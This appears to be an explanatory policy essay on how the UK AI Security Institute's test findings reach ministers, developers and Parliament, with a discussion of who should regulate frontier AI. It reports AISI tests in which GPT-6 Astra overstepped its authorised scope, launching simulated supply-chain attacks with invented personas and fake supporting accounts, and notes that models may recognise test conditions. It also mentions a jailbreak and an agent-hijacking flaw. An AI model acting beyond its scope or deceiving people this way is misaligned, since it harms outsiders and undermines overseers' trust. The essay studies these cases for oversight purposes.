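AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November 2026. Burnham cited it the next day before the Liaison Committee, made up mostly of MPs who chair other Commons committees, which was a quicker hearing than most official advisers get. The government published the letter that afternoon.

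Besides the warning that AI might outpace human control, the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that they thought signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun. They also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data.

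Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants governments to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

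It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences in Downing Street's statement was already in the October Budget. Burnham called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, so he must have already heard some of AISI's concerns. A few days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he suspected the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

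That seems right, because Burnham had shown less interest before. Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On 9 September an opposition leader asked Burnham about reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

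AISI had a more personal route to the previous Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also his AI adviser, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An arrangement like that works well, but a change of Prime Minister can end it.

#### Where the figures came from

AISI based its warning on its own tests and on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the main result of the tests, and the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the companies' figures.

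| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less | AISI |
| Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from under 1 per cent in February | Anthropic |
| AI plays a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work | Anthropic |
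| Each day, an average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI |
| At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its researchers' use of agents in September would have cost about twice their pay, excluding shares | OpenAI |

AISI can measure a model's hacking ability by setting it tasks, but it cannot measure how much of Anthropic's research Claude does, because that work happens inside the company. The directors' claim that self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" therefore depends heavily on what the companies told them. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

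AISI's directors acknowledged that many of the statistics came from developers' internal assessments, so on this part of the subject Burnham's own experts were passing on the companies' information. The figures may well be accurate, but a developer could overstate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and AISI would have trouble detecting either. The directors also pointed out that companies often use their strongest models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them.

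Parliament ran into the same difficulty that week. Anthropic had let METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examine internal data on how far AI was speeding up its research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed confidential information from the public version of METR's report. Liam Byrne, chairman of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company about the redactions.

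Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but a committee can read documents in confidence, and she did not explain in her letter why that would not have been enough.

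AISI planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring models and for openness about automated research. The standards could help a cooperative company decide what to disclose, but AISI would still need the company's permission to check its disclosures.

### What OpenAI and ministers knew about GPT-6 Astra

AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks and asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and carried out a full attack on a simulated open-source project (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra typically wrote malicious code and invented people to submit it. Sometimes it also posted supportive comments from other fake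 accounts.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs. AISI then told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack, the number of runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. AISI warned that Astra might have recognised the simulation, which could explain some of its behaviour.

OpenAI gave customers a more favourable comparison at launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many serious problems with Astra. The software security company Socket gives the numbers as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

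Both results can be correct. OpenAI used tasks from ordinary work, and Astra misbehaved seriously in about one in 1,600 of them. AISI used scenarios where attacking outsiders was a possible way to finish the exercise. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a customer who wants help with routine programming, while AISI's is more relevant to an official worried about agents that attack outsiders on their own initiative.

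OpenAI probably had AISI's main results by the launch, because Socket was already describing AISI's test in early September. The British government knew about the test by 9 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that "only last week" AISI had tested Astra before its public release. If that was literally true, AISI was testing the model within days of the launch, and OpenAI had very little time to respond. It is not publicly known whether ministers saw the results before the launch.

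OpenAI therefore probably knew about the finding despite its late publication, but customers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software had to wait longer for a full account. OpenAI launched Astra with automatic monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. The company says its own experience using Astra shaped this safeguard. AISI's results may have contributed too, but outsiders cannot tell.

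The order of events was similar for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. OpenAI says AISI had tested a pre-release version. The Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber, says Burnham received AISI's findings before his statement on 30 November. The public got them on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

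### What a recipient can do with a finding

The findings on GPT-6.2 Astra came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. Its designers planted no way in and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

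Two test conditions qualify the result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, although without passwords.

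Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre could use the finding to advise organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. On 15 April, after AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was much better at hacking than earlier models, ministers had already warned business leaders that AI was learning to do work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

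In both cases the government acted where it already had the means. It could warn hospitals and businesses without a developer's consent, and those that follow the advice will be safer from every capable model, including foreign ones. But they have to pay for defences against models whose release they had no say in.

Congress can compare a CBO cost estimate with a spending limit that it set beforehand. It is less clear what a minister should do on learning that Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, because no British rule sets a maximum acceptable rate.

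OpenAI has set its own thresholds for when test results require specific safeguards. When it judged that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its framework, it had to protect the model even during internal use. It encrypted saved versions, monitored all work in which the model used tools and paused projects that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI can change the thresholds, but its staff knew what they had to do in response to a result.

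### Faults that developers fixed

Some findings go straight from government testers to a developer's engineers. In 2025 staff at the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents could control the computer remotely and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. That September, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

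Anthropic similarly said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards to block that whole class of attack. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also credits AISI with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before many people use their models.

Companies choose which fixes to announce, so these cases cannot show how often developers ignore a finding. The two sides' interests are also closest in these cases. A developer loses customers if criminals can take over the customers' computers, and a one-day repair requires little work. The same developer could react differently to a finding that it can address only by retraining the model or postponing a launch.

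### Three ways to restrict a model

The clearest decisions to hold back frontier models in 2026 came from the US Commerce Department and OpenAI. The European Commission has a comparable power but does not appear to have used it.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra | A model sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | European Commission |
| Evidence | A way round the safeguards | OpenAI's internal tests | The developer's documents or the AI Office's own evaluation |
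| Basis of the power | Export controls | Control of the model | AI Act, with fines for refusal |
| Outcome | Foreign nationals lost access for some weeks | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | No known case |

The June restrictions on Anthropic's models followed the discovery of a way round their safeguards. It is unclear who found it, how much harm it made possible or whether the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined it. The restrictions also fit the evidence poorly, because an American criminal could have used the same weakness but export controls let the department restrict only foreigners. AISI's testers have always found such a weakness in the models they test, so it cannot by itself explain why officials singled out Anthropic's.

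The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, but no public test result shows what had improved. It may have had other evidence that it could not publish. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 1 September that Anthropic had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). His remark suggests that the company's cooperation mattered, though that cooperation could have included fixing the weakness.

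Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision was simpler because OpenAI had both the test results and the power to stop the release, and did not need to persuade anyone outside the company.

AISI published its evidence of a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra on the same day, but that model stayed on sale. OpenAI made the decision both times. The different outcomes do not prove that it takes its own tests more seriously than the government's, since the fault in GPT-6.1 may have been worse. OpenAI also decided on its own authority to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

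The European Commission has the closest thing to a planned route from a test to a restriction. After requesting information about a model or evaluating it, the Commission can ask the developer under Article 93 of the AI Act to reduce a serious risk, limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first discuss remedies with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. These talks give the developer a chance to fix the problem, but they could take months while customers keep using the model.

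### The plan in *Guardrails for Growth*

Byrne's committee proposed a British system in its report *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept and answer to Parliament for that decision. AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules.

The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants these rules to apply during development because some models cannot reliably be recalled once many people have copies.

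Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds, and each developer judges whether its own models meet its thresholds. The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, starting with the lack of agreed definitions of unacceptable harm and of risk thresholds. The list also includes a lack of powers to access models, make developers report incidents and stop unsafe releases.

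With thresholds in place, a minister would have known before the Astra tests what rate of unauthorised attacks was acceptable and under what conditions. Such a threshold would be hard to set because the rate depends so much on the scenario and the instructions. A rule could instead require a developer to explain any unauthorised attack and retest the model before release, which would still give AISI's finding a definite consequence.

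The plan is limited because a British regulator could not easily stop training in the United States. The committee wants ministers to publish within three months their aims for the G20, including cooperation on model access, but says international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

It called for a bill in the next parliamentary session. In a statement on 30 November, Downing Street promised to pass the existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention the proposed AI bill or its regulator.

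### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The best argument for separating testing from licensing is that AISI helps developers improve their safeguards. If it also licensed models, it would be judging the results of its own advice. Staff who had spent a month helping a company repair a model might find it hard to conclude that the repairs had failed.

Separating testing from launch decisions also makes it easier to see who is responsible for what. A tester can say how often a model carried out an attack, but deciding whether the benefits justify the risk involves a value judgement. CBO leaves such judgements to elected members. If testers had to approve or block each launch, they might be tempted to describe an uncertain result as clearer than it was to support their decision.

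Under the committee's plan, AISI's evidence would go to a regulator that could punish developers, who would soon learn to treat a request from AISI as the first stage of enforcement. This makes it less convincing that developers would be more open with AISI because it cannot punish them itself, as some people expect.

Supporters of a combined body point to AISI's expertise. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 opinion article in LabourList, says this expertise makes the institute well placed to become the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become a statutory body within a system that licenses developers.

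Their argument has some force because so few people can test frontier models. A new regulator might recruit AISI's best staff, leaving both bodies weak. If it hired only lawyers and administrators, it would depend on AISI for information much as ministers now depend on developers. Handing a case from one body to the other would also take time, which matters when testers get a model only days before its launch. After a disaster, the regulator could blame AISI's evidence, and AISI could blame the minister's threshold.

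Other industries have tried both separating assessment from decision-making and combining the two. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. The board can therefore criticise the regulator when weak rules contributed to a crash. In American medicines regulation, the Food and Drug Administration both assesses a company's trials and decides whether to approve the drug. That works partly because the company must supply the evidence and cannot sell the drug until the agency is satisfied.

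The committee's plan would similarly require AI developers to substantiate their safety claims. The regulator would then spend much of its time judging the developers' evidence, and AISI would check the doubtful parts. The regulator would need fewer testers than AISI has, but enough to recognise a weak test and to ask AISI why it had missed something.

On balance, the case for keeping AISI separate from the regulator is stronger, mainly because AISI's advice to developers is useful and would be hard to combine with licensing them. AISI could still have a legal right of access and a duty to publish without becoming a regulator. Parliament could leave release decisions to the regulator but require it to respond to each serious finding before launch. The regulator could still disregard the evidence, as the Senate disregarded CBO's usual baseline in 2025, but it would have to give public reasons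 for taking no action.
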